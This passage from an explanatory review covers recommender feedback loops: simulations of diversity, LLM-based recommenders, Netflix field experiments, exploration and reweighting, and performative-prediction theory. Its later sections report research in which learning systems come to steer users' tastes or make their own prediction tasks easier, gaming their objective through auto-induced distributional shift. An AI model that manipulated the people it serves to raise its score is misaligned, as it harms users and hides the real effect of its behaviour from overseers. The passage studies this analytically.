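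Comparing a recommender trained once with one trained repeatedly gives good evidence that the loop itself matters, at least inside the simulation. However, the size of the effect depends partly on how strongly the simulated users respond to rank. They know on average 98% of an item's value to them in advance, but they discount an item in position n by the factor n^(−0.8). An item in tenth place must therefore look more than six times as valuable as the top item for the user to choose it. Chaney and colleagues report that other forms of this discount gave the same results, but no such discount would apply to a user who searches for what they want.

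*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) starts from two datasets of real user histories. The first contains purchases that Amazon customers in the United States volunteered to share, from which the researchers kept 1,021 users and 1,448 items. The items include "coffee" and "electrical outlet", so they are kinds of product rather than particular goods. The second covers 366 users of the music service Last.fm and 9,254 artists.

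The simulation trains a recommender on the early months and then runs for 24 months. Each simulated user takes as many items each day as the real user did. The adoption rate, η, is the probability that a choice comes from the recommender's top 20 items. Otherwise the user chooses alone, from a set that is 40% items popular with everyone, 40% items the user has often chosen before, and 20% items new to the user. At the end of each month the recommender retrains on what users have chosen. The researchers tested eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each combination five times.

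They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. They computed it for each user's history and for all users together.

Comparing the end points suggests that recommenders broaden individual consumption. On Last.fm, users with higher adoption rates finished with much more even listening. On Amazon, the change was small and varied by recommender. Total demand on Amazon became more concentrated. One recommender, SpectralCF, raised the collective Gini from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. With SpectralCF, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86.4% less. For three of the eight recommenders, the average similarity between Amazon users more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption. On Last.fm, it rose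 by 15% at most. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues had used only the Amazon data and interpreted such results as a trade-off in which individuals diversify while the market concentrates.

The 2026 paper also follows each simulation month by month. Individual consumption became steadily less even over the 24 months, on both datasets and at every adoption rate. With higher adoption rates, users' consumption was more diverse at the start but still declined in diversity. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop narrows what people consume.

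Diversity does decline in the simulation, but the cause is less clear. It fell even at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody takes anything from the recommender, so something other than recommendation must explain at least part of the decline. One possible cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws heavily on popular items and past favourites. Another is the way diversity is measured. A shopper who has bought coffee, soap and a lamp once each has a Gini of 0. If she then buys coffee every month for two years, it rises to 0.59, although she has dropped nothing and no algorithm was involved. If the monthly figures cover users' whole histories, as the definition suggests, ordinary repeat purchases would raise them.

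The natural way to find out what recommenders add is to compare results at different adoption rates on the same date, which is the end-point comparison that the paper criticises. On Last.fm, this comparison still favours the recommenders, though not always for a good reason. Under SpectralCF, listening became more even mainly because people spread their plays across artists they already knew. ItemKNN, which suggests items similar to those a user has chosen before, did bring new listeners to obscure artists. The month-by-month results show the risk of judging a system at one date, but they do not show that following recommendations made individuals' consumption narrower than it would otherwise have been.

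### Recommenders built on language models

Language models might weaken this loop, because they bring knowledge from outside the platform's log. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, notes that off-the-shelf language models often favour popular items less than traditional recommenders do, although they can also amplify existing biases. Their outside knowledge helps most with new items, which have no history of clicks.

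Training them on a platform's data could bring the problem back. Some generative recommenders write out an item's identifier piece by piece, as a chatbot writes a sentence. *LLM Biases* (2026) argues mathematically that pieces common in the training data gain an early advantage, which multiplies at each step. If a popular item were favoured by a factor of 1.2 at each of three steps, its overall advantage would be a factor of about 1.7. The extra exposure then adds more examples of that item to the next round of data. The proof covers a simplified early stage of training, and later training could offset the effect.

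Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, tested three systems on film, book and local-business data over five rounds of retraining. The first used a language model to invent extra interactions for items with no history, the second used one to write user and item profiles, and the third used one to recommend items directly. From the start, the first two favoured popular items more than users' real choices did. The third did not, but the bias towards popular items grew in all three systems between the first and last rounds.

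Retraining also did not remove invented information. The direct recommender named nonexistent items in 4% of its film recommendations and 13% of its business recommendations. The profile writer gave 93% of film users the wrong occupation, often film critic, and this rate was no better after five rounds. User groups also moved further apart in the direct recommender's internal representation, while a conventional recommender under the same procedure showed little or no such separation.

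The main experiments were a stress test in which users consume everything the system recommends and nothing else, so no independent choice contradicts its recommendations. The language models were also old by 2026 standards. GPT-4o generated the invented interactions and profiles, and a small open model from 2022 made the direct recommendations. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about current models. The persistence of the errors is more informative, because a system that counts its own suggestions as evidence of demand has nothing to correct it, however good the model is.

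### What field studies find

The best recent field evidence suggests that recommenders do not concentrate consumption on fewer titles. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender from the start of the experiment, while the other received every improvement released during that time. The paper measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all titles, which is 0.5 if two titles split consumption equally and 0.1 if ten do.

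With the improved system, recommendations became 5.7% less concentrated and viewing 1.2% less. Subscribers played 1.2% more distinct titles and watched for 0.37% longer. The gains went mostly to moderately popular titles, at the expense of the top 5%, and the least popular half of the catalogue hardly benefited. Aridor and colleagues explain this by assuming that a recommender favours popular titles when it has too little data about the alternatives. Better methods learn more from the same data, but there is still too little data about obscure titles. If they are right, selective feedback still affects the least popular half.

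All the authors worked at Netflix. The experiment compares an old recommender with a newer one, both of which use data on what people watch, so it does not test what retraining does when engineers leave a system alone. A feedback loop could be narrowing what people watch under both recommenders, while better engineering in the newer one more than makes up for it.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), another Netflix study, used a model of viewers' choices to estimate the effects of other recommenders. Replacing the current system with one that recommends by popularity would cut engagement by 12% and greatly reduce the diversity of viewing. Matrix factorisation, an older personalised method, would cut engagement by 4% and also reduce diversity. It was among the recommenders that homogenised users in the simulations of Chaney and colleagues, so these estimates suggest that results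 for older methods may overstate how much newer ones homogenise users.

Other field evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. Aridor and colleagues cite a Spotify experiment as evidence that personalisation spread total listening over more products, while Barlacchi and colleagues list the same experiment among studies in which recommendations narrowed listening. Both can be true if each person listens to a narrower range but those ranges differ between people.

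The simulations make several assumptions that do not hold in the field. The simulated recommenders keep the same design throughout, while Netflix keeps changing its own. Barlacchi and colleagues also simulate a fixed set of items, whereas titles constantly enter and leave Netflix. New items alone do not explain the difference, though, since the communities in Chaney and colleagues' study became more alike even with ten new items at every step. How users choose probably matters more. When simulated users rarely look past the top of the list, or accept everything, the recommender's data mostly reflect its own rankings. Real users also search, ignore suggestions and close the app.

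The field experiments' 60 days may be too short for a slow feedback loop to appear. The simulations show that repeated retraining can concentrate consumption under plausible conditions, but the Netflix results show that consumption can still become less concentrated when a recommender is well maintained. Neither shows how much a commercial recommender would narrow consumption if nobody improved it for two years.

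### Exploration and reweighting

Exploration directly addresses selective feedback, and with two videos it loses very few clicks. If B's true click rate had been 9%, showing it 500 times would have lost the feed about five clicks out of 1,000. But a feed with a million untested videos cannot learn much about them from 500 showings, and most of them will be worse than the videos it already favours.

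The Netflix estimates suggest an upper limit on how much engagement exploration could lose, since entirely random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, with almost no gain in diversity. If the loss scaled in proportion, making 5% of recommendations random would reduce engagement by about 0.8%. That is only a rough guess, but two months of engineering at Netflix raised viewing time by just 0.37%, so a company could easily regard 0.8% as a large loss.

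Bandit methods make exploration more efficient by focusing it on the items with the least data. Upper confidence bound, one of the methods that Jiang and colleagues simulated, adds a bonus to each item's estimated click rate. The bonus shrinks as the system shows the item more often. With their formula, A and B would each start with a bonus of about 42 percentage points after 100 showings. The system would show A next, and A's bonus would shrink until the system showed B again, within about 20 showings. As evidence accumulates, the bonuses become small and the system mostly shows the better video.

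Exploration can also have unintended effects. The sleep reminders served as exploration for the Chinese platform and, according to Luo and colleagues, made its feed better at keeping people awake.

Reweighting is meant to correct the log instead of the feed. In the standard form, the system records the probability with which it showed each item, and the operator divides each response by that probability. With 5% exploration, each click on B counts as 1/0.05, or 20 clicks. B's 60 clicks therefore count as 1,200 out of 10,000 showings, which gives the correct click rate of 12% for a feed that showed only B. The same weights can keep A's far more numerous rows from dominating a model trained on both videos together.

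Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. Because each click on B counts twenty times, the estimate of 12% would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. If the feed had shown B only 0.5% of the time, each click would count 200 times and the typical error would be nearly 5 points. Operators can cap the weights to reduce the noise, but this brings back some of the original bias. Reweighting also depends on an accurate record of how likely each showing was, and on some exploration, because there are no responses to reweight if the feed never shows B.

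In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users in their simulated communities less alike while also giving them more value. There is still little evidence on whether such remedies last. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy for this kind of loop over repeated retraining or on live users. Just over half of those measured only performance, such as clicks, without checking whether the system treated items or users more fairly. The reviewers also cite simulations in which remedies that worked at first stopped working after many rounds of retraining.

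## Retraining on a world the model has altered

Exploration and reweighting make up for responses missing from a log, but they don't help when the log is complete and the predictions have changed the outcomes in it. Suppose a navigation app predicts the delay on every road in a city, and roadside sensors measure the actual delay everywhere, so there is no selective feedback, even on roads that the app's users avoid. When the app predicts little delay on a side street, drivers turn into the street and slow it down. A deployed model's effect on the quantities it predicts is called a performative effect.

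The two-video feed had selective feedback but no performative effect, because its estimates never changed how likely viewers were to click on video B. More data about B would have corrected those estimates. The navigation app's own predictions had produced the traffic it measured, so more sensors would measure that traffic more accurately without correcting the app.

### The distribution map

Supervised learning normally assumes that the model cannot affect the source of its examples. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) lets the source depend on the model. In the paper, θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, and a function D, called the distribution map, gives the distribution of data D(θ) that arises once an operator deploys a model with those parameters. If nobody reacts to the predictions, D(θ) is the same for every θ and the problem is ordinary supervised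 learning.

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the examples, so an operator cannot calculate the performative risk of a new model from data collected under the old one.

In practice, operators deploy a model, collect data, and then retrain, replacing the model with whichever one has the lowest average loss on those data. Perdomo and colleagues call this cycle repeated risk minimisation. A stable point is a model that the cycle leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces.

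In a simple example, a feed predicts a clip's average watch time as a single number, θ seconds. The feed shows clips with higher predictions more prominently, and viewers watch prominent clips for longer. The actual average is 10 + εθ seconds, where ε (epsilon) is how strongly watch time responds to the prediction. With squared loss, (z − θ)², where z is a viewer's actual watch time, the best single prediction is the average, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + εθ. Starting from θ = 0, three values of ε produce three different sequences of predictions.

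| Retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 1 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 | 8.4 |
| Long run | 20 | grows without limit | 5.3 |

With ε = 0.5, the predictions approach 20, which is a stable point because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With ε = 1.2, each rise in the prediction causes a larger rise in watch time, and the predictions run away. (The formula does have a stable point at −50, but a negative watch time is meaningless, and retraining moves away from it in any case.)

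A negative ε fits the navigation app better than the feed. If the app predicts no delay on a road, drivers crowd in and cause a delay of 10 minutes. If it then predicts 10 minutes, most drivers stay away and the delay falls to one minute. The swings shrink until the app predicts 5.3 minutes, which is correct. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes another self-defeating prediction, by an employment service. People with a high predicted risk of long unemployment are more likely to get a training place, and if the training works, they find a job sooner.

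### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions.

- The loss is γ-strongly convex. As the parameters change, the loss curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ (gamma). The data therefore single out one best model, and a slight change in the data cannot move it far.
- The loss is β-smooth. If an example or the parameters change by a small amount, the slope of the loss changes by at most β (beta) times that amount. A slight change in one example therefore has only a limited pull on the fit.
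- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining approaches a single stable point from any starting model. This is because refitting two models, each on the data it has produced, multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. After k rounds, the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance.

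For squared loss, the slope with respect to θ is 2(θ − z), which changes by 2 for each unit change in θ or z. Both β and γ are therefore 2, and the threshold is 1. If the response moves every viewer's watch time by the same amount, the sensitivity is the absolute value of ε. When ε is 0.5, the distance to the stable point halves with every retraining, so ten rounds reduce an initial gap of 20 seconds to about 0.02 seconds. When ε is −0.9, the distance takes between six and seven rounds to halve.

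Without strong convexity, retraining can fail however weak the feedback. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear in θ, and θ must lie between −1 and 1. The loss is always lowest at one end of this range, and a tiny change in the data can reverse the slope and move the minimum to the other end. Retraining then jumps between −1 and 1 for ever.

"Performative Prediction" (2020) simulated a bank that retrains its credit-scoring model while applicants adjust details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. The applicants' records were real, but a formula generated the adjustments. The model stopped changing within a few rounds of retraining when applicants responded weakly, and kept changing when they responded strongly.

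### Stable and optimal points

An optimal point is a model with the lowest possible performative risk. It need not be stable, and a stable point need not be optimal. Suppose that in the feed with ε = 0.5, higher predictions also make watch times more variable, because prominent placement brings in people with little interest in the clip. Let the variance be v + θ, where v is a fixed amount. Squared loss averages out to the variance plus the square of the gap between the prediction and the true average, so

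PR(θ) = v + θ + (10 − 0.5θ)²

Retraining still ends at 20, because the best fit depends only on the average. The risk there is v + 20. The risk is lowest at θ = 18, where the true average is 19. The prediction is then one second too low, but the variance is smaller, so the risk is v + 18 + 1 = v + 19.

An operator at the stable point, where the model predicts 20, would not discover from the log that deploying 18 would lower the loss. On data collected while the model predicted 20, a prediction of 18 has an average loss of v + 20 + 4 = v + 24, compared with v + 20 for a prediction of 20. Only deploying 18 would change the data and bring the loss down to v + 19. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers because a stable model always looks optimal on the data it produces. They distinguish learning, which lowers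 performative risk by fitting the current data better, from steering, which lowers it by moving the data towards something easier to predict.

When predictions steer behaviour, a deliberately inaccurate model can have a lower loss than an accurate one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, and its predictions push people further in the direction they already lean. With suitable numbers, the stable model predicts 75% for one group and is exactly right, while the optimal model predicts 83% when the true figure is 77%. The exaggeration reduces accuracy but makes the group's behaviour less uncertain, and the total loss falls from 0.188 to 0.183. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) studies yes-or-no outcomes over repeated deployments and finds that minimising performative risk changes how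 the data evolve, with effects that compound from one model to the next.

The two kinds of point are close together when feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for a strongly convex loss, they lie at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes as an example changes. A company that barely influences its users therefore loses little by simply retraining.

### What the theorem leaves out

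The distribution map depends only on the current model, so a given model produces the same data whenever an operator deploys it. People's habits usually change more slowly. Suppose that between retrainings the average watch time moves only a tenth of the way towards 10 + εθ, and that both the average and the prediction start at 10 seconds. Each retraining then replaces θ with (0.9 + 0.1ε)θ + 1. After ten rounds, the prediction is 14 seconds if ε is 0.5 and 23 if ε is 1.2. After a hundred, it is just under 20 in the first case and about 385 in the second. In the second case the prediction grows without limit, but by so little at each step that a short trial could easily miss the problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work showing that retraining can still converge when effects build up like this, provided that the data are not too sensitive to the model or to earlier data.

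Modern recommenders are neural networks, whose loss is not strongly convex in their parameters. Swapping two of a network's internal units changes the parameters but leaves every prediction the same, so no single set of parameters fits the data best. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an extension that measures sensitivity by differences in predictions rather than in parameters. It does not require the loss to be convex in the parameters, but it needs a stronger condition on how the data respond to the model.

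Other companies' models can affect the same data. Suppose two platforms promote the same clips, and the average watch time on both is 10 + 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two platforms' predictions. If only one platform retrains, its feedback strength is 0.6 and its predictions converge. If both retrain from the same starting point, the average becomes 10 + 1.2θ, where θ is their shared prediction, and the predictions keep growing. An engineer who tested either platform alone would miss this problem. Similarly, trading models train on prices that respond to many traders at once.

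A cutoff can rule out a stable point. In a simplified example, a school gives extra help to pupils whose predicted risk of dropping out is above 50%, every pupil has the same risk, and the help always works. If the model predicts 0%, nobody gets help and everyone drops out. Refitted on that year's data, the model predicts 100%, so everyone gets help and nobody drops out, and the next model predicts 0% again. No prediction matches the outcome it produces. Sensitivity has no finite value here because even a tiny change in the prediction changes every pupil's outcome if it crosses the cutoff.

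### Measurements on real platforms

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how strongly a search engine's ranking affects clicks. They did this without the search engine's cooperation by building a browser extension that randomly rearranged results before the page appeared. Over five months, the extension recorded about 57,000 clicks by 85 volunteers, nearly all on Google.

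When the extension swapped the top two results, the click rate of Google's original top result fell from 43% to 24%. Moving that result down two places lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points, more than half. For searches where Google showed a box of shopping offers, the top result got 66% fewer clicks on a page with the box and adverts, where it was also moved down one place, than on a page without them.

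The researchers use these figures to estimate performative power, the largest average change a platform could cause in its users' behaviour by choosing among a given set of actions. They tested only mild rearrangements, so the figures are a lower bound. They recruited the volunteers personally, which makes the sample unrepresentative, but the European Commission's competition case against Google had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in Britain.

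In every arrangement tested, the top result received the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to stable for a search engine that ranks results by clicks and does not personalise them. The convergence theorem's conditions guarantee a single stable point, so a system with several does not meet them. Such a search engine could settle on an inferior order and keep it because its own click data would support it. Clicks still carry information about quality, though. Google's original first result drew more clicks in the top position than the other results did when they took its place, so an operator who corrects for position could tell the orders apart.

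*Performative Power* (2022) describes how to estimate a recommender's influence from existing data. It cites earlier research that measured how an advert's position on a search page affects its click rate.

These measurements show how people respond to a ranking, but not how their responses change the next model. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) comes closer to observing the whole loop. It studies Zillow, an American property website that publishes automatic estimates of home values, called Zestimates. The study used Zillow's updates to its algorithm as a natural experiment, since an update can change a home's estimate when nothing about the home has changed. Listing and sale outcomes responded significantly to the estimates, and the algorithm quickly revised its estimates for a home and for comparable homes after a listing or sale.

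In Fu and colleagues' simulations, as in the example with ε = 0.5, disturbances to the housing market faded instead of growing. The evidence for the response is stronger than the evidence for the fading, because it comes from actual listings and sales rather than a model of them. A disturbance can still harm someone who sells before it fades, and the risk may be uneven. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* reports that the estimates tend to be more accurate in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

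Ordinary logs rarely allow such measurements. If a model always makes the same prediction in the same circumstances, the log contains no identical cases with different predictions, so an analyst cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the circumstances. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recommend recording each prediction with its outcome, and list conditions, such as some randomness in the predictions, that let an analyst recover the effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops a test that intervenes on predictions and checks whether outcomes change. To estimate how many cases the test needs, the paper assumes that the effect is equally strong for everyone. The Google experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the effect of position there varied with the type of search.

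None of these studies gives a value of ε for a commercial recommender's retraining cycle. But they show that influence can be strong, and much of the theory published in 2025 and 2026 no longer assumes it is weak.

### Results for strong feedback

Randomising between models can restore stability where no single stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study operators who pick a model at random from a collection for each prediction. The collection is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the collection produced. A learning method is called no-regret if its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that the successive models of any no-regret method form a stable collection, to within an error that shrinks over time.

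The result holds however people respond, even with cutoffs. In the school example, an operator who refits on all years' data instead of only the latest year's would predict 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, then 60%, eventually settling near 50%. Finding a single stable model can be far harder. Even when one exists, the general problem with strong feedback is as hard as computing equilibria in games, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

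This stability guarantees little about outcomes. The school's predictions settle near the cutoff, alternating between just above it and exactly on it, so every other year nobody gets help and everyone drops out. A model that always predicted a 100% chance of dropping out would be wrong every year but keep every pupil in school. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, proving that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

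Stability does not rule out extreme predictions either. If ε is 1.2 and the feed's predictions must lie between 0 and 100 seconds, retraining drives them up to 100. Viewers then watch for 130 seconds on average, but the closest permitted prediction is 100, so the model is stable.

Deploying each new model also takes time and money. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a large platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With the no-regret approach and a convex loss, reducing the error tenfold can take a hundred times as many deployments. The paper's new method needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to d log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the error the operator will accept, so a tenfold reduction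 in error adds only a fixed number of deployments.

That is a large reduction for a model with 20 parameters, but a neural network may have billions. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the permitted error is small, and construct a non-convex loss for which even random mixtures cannot come close to stability. Their results are therefore more useful for simple scoring formulas than for the largest recommenders.

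*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that regularisation, a common training technique that penalises large predictions, can stabilise a single model under strong feedback. If the loss becomes (z − θ)² + δθ², each retraining replaces θ with (10 + εθ)/(1 + δ). With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 33.3 seconds instead of growing without limit. Viewers then watch for 50 seconds on average, so the predictions are a third too low.

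For a ranker, that error may not matter. The 10 in the formula is what Hardt calls a stable signal, the part of watch time that depends on the clip's quality and not on the prediction. A weaker clip with a signal of 8 would settle at 26.7 seconds, so the feed would still rank the two correctly. But this depends on all clips responding equally to promotion. If the weaker clip had a feedback strength of 1.3, its prediction would settle at 40 and it would overtake the better one. Hardt's proof also allows the feed to change how often each kind of clip appears, as long as no kind disappears from the data. A feed that stops showing video B breaks that condition, so selective feedback can undo a guarantee about performative effects.

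The model usually affects only part of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that the unaffected part makes convergence easier. If the model can't influence a quarter of the data, feedback of strength 1.2 acts like feedback of strength 0.9, and the predictions converge. However, outside events also move the stable point, and after a large shift the model has to catch up again.

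Hardt shows that in a steady environment, an operator can calculate the strength of feedback, ε, from three successive models. In the first example, the predictions were 10, 15 and 17.5. The second change was half the first, so ε is 0.5, and the operator could calculate the stable point of 20 before retraining reached it. Real estimates would also contain sampling error, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops confidence intervals for models trained under these conditions. A change in the environment is harder to allow for. If a public holiday added one second to everyone's watch time before the third model, the predictions would be 10, 15 and 18.5, and the same calculation would give an ε of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

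## Whether a learning recommender steers its users

In the watch-time example, ε measures how much longer people watch a clip when the feed promotes it, but not why. Some viewers may watch because the clip was at the top of the screen. Others may have acquired a taste for similar clips after seeing so many, and would look for more on another app. Critics of recommenders worry about such changes in taste, especially when systems learn to produce them. This worry combines three claims.

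- Influence: recommendations change what users want.
- Incentive: training gives a system a higher score for causing such changes.
- Learned steering: deployed systems have learned to cause the changes, because doing so raised their scores.

If certain clips change a user's tastes so that the user watches more, those clips increase later watch time. A learning method that favours whatever increases watch time will therefore come to favour those clips. The program can learn to steer users in this way even if nobody intends it and it has no concept of taste.

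But the learning method has to connect the later watch time with the earlier clips, and a model that learns only from the seconds watched on each clip has no direct way to do so. The method also has to distinguish the extra watch time from the effects of everything else that influences viewing. Influence alone is not evidence of steering, because users' interests became extreme in simulations by Jiang and colleagues even when the recommender simply showed each user their five favourite items.

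### Auto-induced distribution shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term in its title for changes in a system's inputs that the system's own behaviour causes. A recommender's inputs include its users, and its feed can change their interests. For instance, showing someone a false news story can make it seem more believable the next time they see it. The feed can also change who uses the service, as when inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. Either way, the recommender's predictions may improve only because its users have become easier to predict.

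Some shifts of this kind are welcome. A collision-warning system makes drivers brake, which prevents some of the crashes it predicts.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the system's score. They call it revealed if the learning method, given enough capacity and training, would find and adopt that behaviour, and hidden otherwise. They say the system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way once trained. The argument from influence and incentive establishes only that an incentive is present.

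To find out which learning methods reveal such incentives, the researchers built two simple tests. In one, a model predicts two random numbers each round, and training penalises its squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 raises the average penalty by 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 in the next round. A model fails the test if it learns to make its task easier in this way instead of predicting better.

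A feed with two kinds of clip can illustrate the other test, which is for reinforcement learning. A comedy clip holds a viewer for 10 seconds. An episode of a serial holds the viewer for 8, but it builds an appetite that makes them watch the next clip, of either kind, for 4 seconds longer. The seconds watched therefore depend on the previous clip as well as the current one.

| Previous clip | Comedy now | Serial now |
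|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 10 | 8 |
| Serial | 14 | 12 |

Showing comedy instead of the serial always adds 2 seconds to the current clip but takes 4 seconds off the next. A feed that always shows comedy averages 10 seconds a clip, and one that always shows the serial averages 12. The rewards in the actual test follow the same pattern on a different scale. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so only the immediate reward counts and the program should always choose the equivalent of comedy. It fails the test if it mostly chooses the equivalent of the serial.

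### Selection by later results

Learners given ordinary training on immediate rewards passed both tests. The researchers also tried adding population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner at once. At set intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed the tests, even though each copy still learned only from immediate rewards.

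In the feed example, suppose a company trains twenty models on immediate watch time and each month copies those whose users watch longest. By chance, one model shows the serial more often than the others. Each showing loses 2 seconds of immediate watch time, but the model's users watch more overall, so the company copies it. This copying makes serials more common, even though none of the twenty models has learned that they increase later watch time.

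Failures were more common when selection was more frequent, and they occurred even when selection followed every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's latest choice usually resembles the one before. A model that shows the serial now probably showed it last time too, so it is probably already collecting the 4 extra seconds.

This correlation can mislead a single program even without selection. A feed that shows only comedy for a while averages about 10 seconds of viewing per clip, and one that shows only the serial averages about 12. A method that compares those averages can rate the serial as highly as comedy, although at any moment comedy would hold the viewer for 2 seconds longer. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 made this mistake in three of five runs, choosing the equivalent of the serial 80% to 90% of the time. Training a system only on immediate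 rewards therefore does not guarantee that it will ignore later ones.

As a remedy, the researchers tried context swapping, which rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment. If a model gives up 2 seconds to build a viewer's appetite, it is then moved to another copy, and a different model gets the benefit. Swapping brought failures in both tests close to the level of ordinary training, but with ten learners and selection after every round, the unwanted choice still made up as much as 20% of choices.

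Context swapping did not work well in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender. There, showing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and users become more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interests them. Selecting among 20 learners by accuracy every ten steps made predictions improve faster. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and typically left only one type of user after a few hundred steps. The researchers built these ways of changing users into the simulation, so the results are not evidence about real readers. Training with and without selection can still be usefully compared, because the stated goal was the same in both.

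Companies also choose between versions of a recommender by their later results, but they usually compare a handful of designs over weeks. This selection is much weaker than replacing a fifth of a population every ten steps, and the experiments do not cover it.

### Immediate and long-horizon objectives

A company can also reward the recommender directly for users' later behaviour. With a discount factor of γ, showing the serial in the feed example is worth 8 + 4γ seconds, compared with 10 for comedy. Long-horizon reinforcement learning will therefore favour the serial whenever γ is above 0.5. Because the training objective includes the later effect, this preference does not depend on an accident of selection.

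An early industrial example is a recommender that YouTube described in 2019. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it used REINFORCE, a method that makes a logged choice more or less probable depending on the reward that followed it. The system summarised a user's watch history as a list of numbers, then gave each of roughly a million videos a probability. Its main measure of success was the time users spent watching. An older policy had chosen the logged videos, so the training also had to correct for that policy's choices, as in the reweighting described earlier.

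Because YouTube shows several videos at once, the system multiplied each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹, where K is the number of videos shown and π is the probability the system assigns to the video. With ten videos shown, the multiplier is about 9.1 for a video with a probability of 1%, but only 0.02 for one with a probability of 50%. Updates therefore do little to raise the probability of a video that is already almost certain to appear, which leaves room for others.

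The learned policy ran only part of YouTube's recommender, so it did not control everything people saw. REINFORCE also does not have to optimize for distant rewards. Krueger and colleagues used it with a discount factor of 0 as their example of training on immediate rewards. How far ahead a system optimizes depends on the discount factor and on what its designers count as a reward.

*RecoMind* (2025) describes a video recommender that uses reinforcement learning to improve a user's satisfaction over one session. In a test on 40 million users, the recommender increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, compared with a policy that looked only one step ahead. An objective limited to one session can reward the system for putting a user in the mood for more videos, but not for creating a taste that only shows up the following week.

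Kuaishou has tried a longer horizon, using a model that estimates the long-run value of a relationship between a user and a creator (*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, 2025). The company tested the model on 20% of its short-video users in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131%, and weekly retention, the share of users who come back, rose by 0.021%. The paper calls even a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant for a platform of Kuaishou's size.

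Pinterest, an app for collecting images, extends its recommender's time horizon by training it on what users do later. In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), the model learns from whether people return to saved images within a day or a week. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, this raised clicks on revisited images by 0.95% to 1.42%, with larger gains over seven days than on the same day. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) goes further by crediting a recommendation with engagement that comes after the immediate response. Pinterest tested this on 1.5% of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks and reported gains in engagement.

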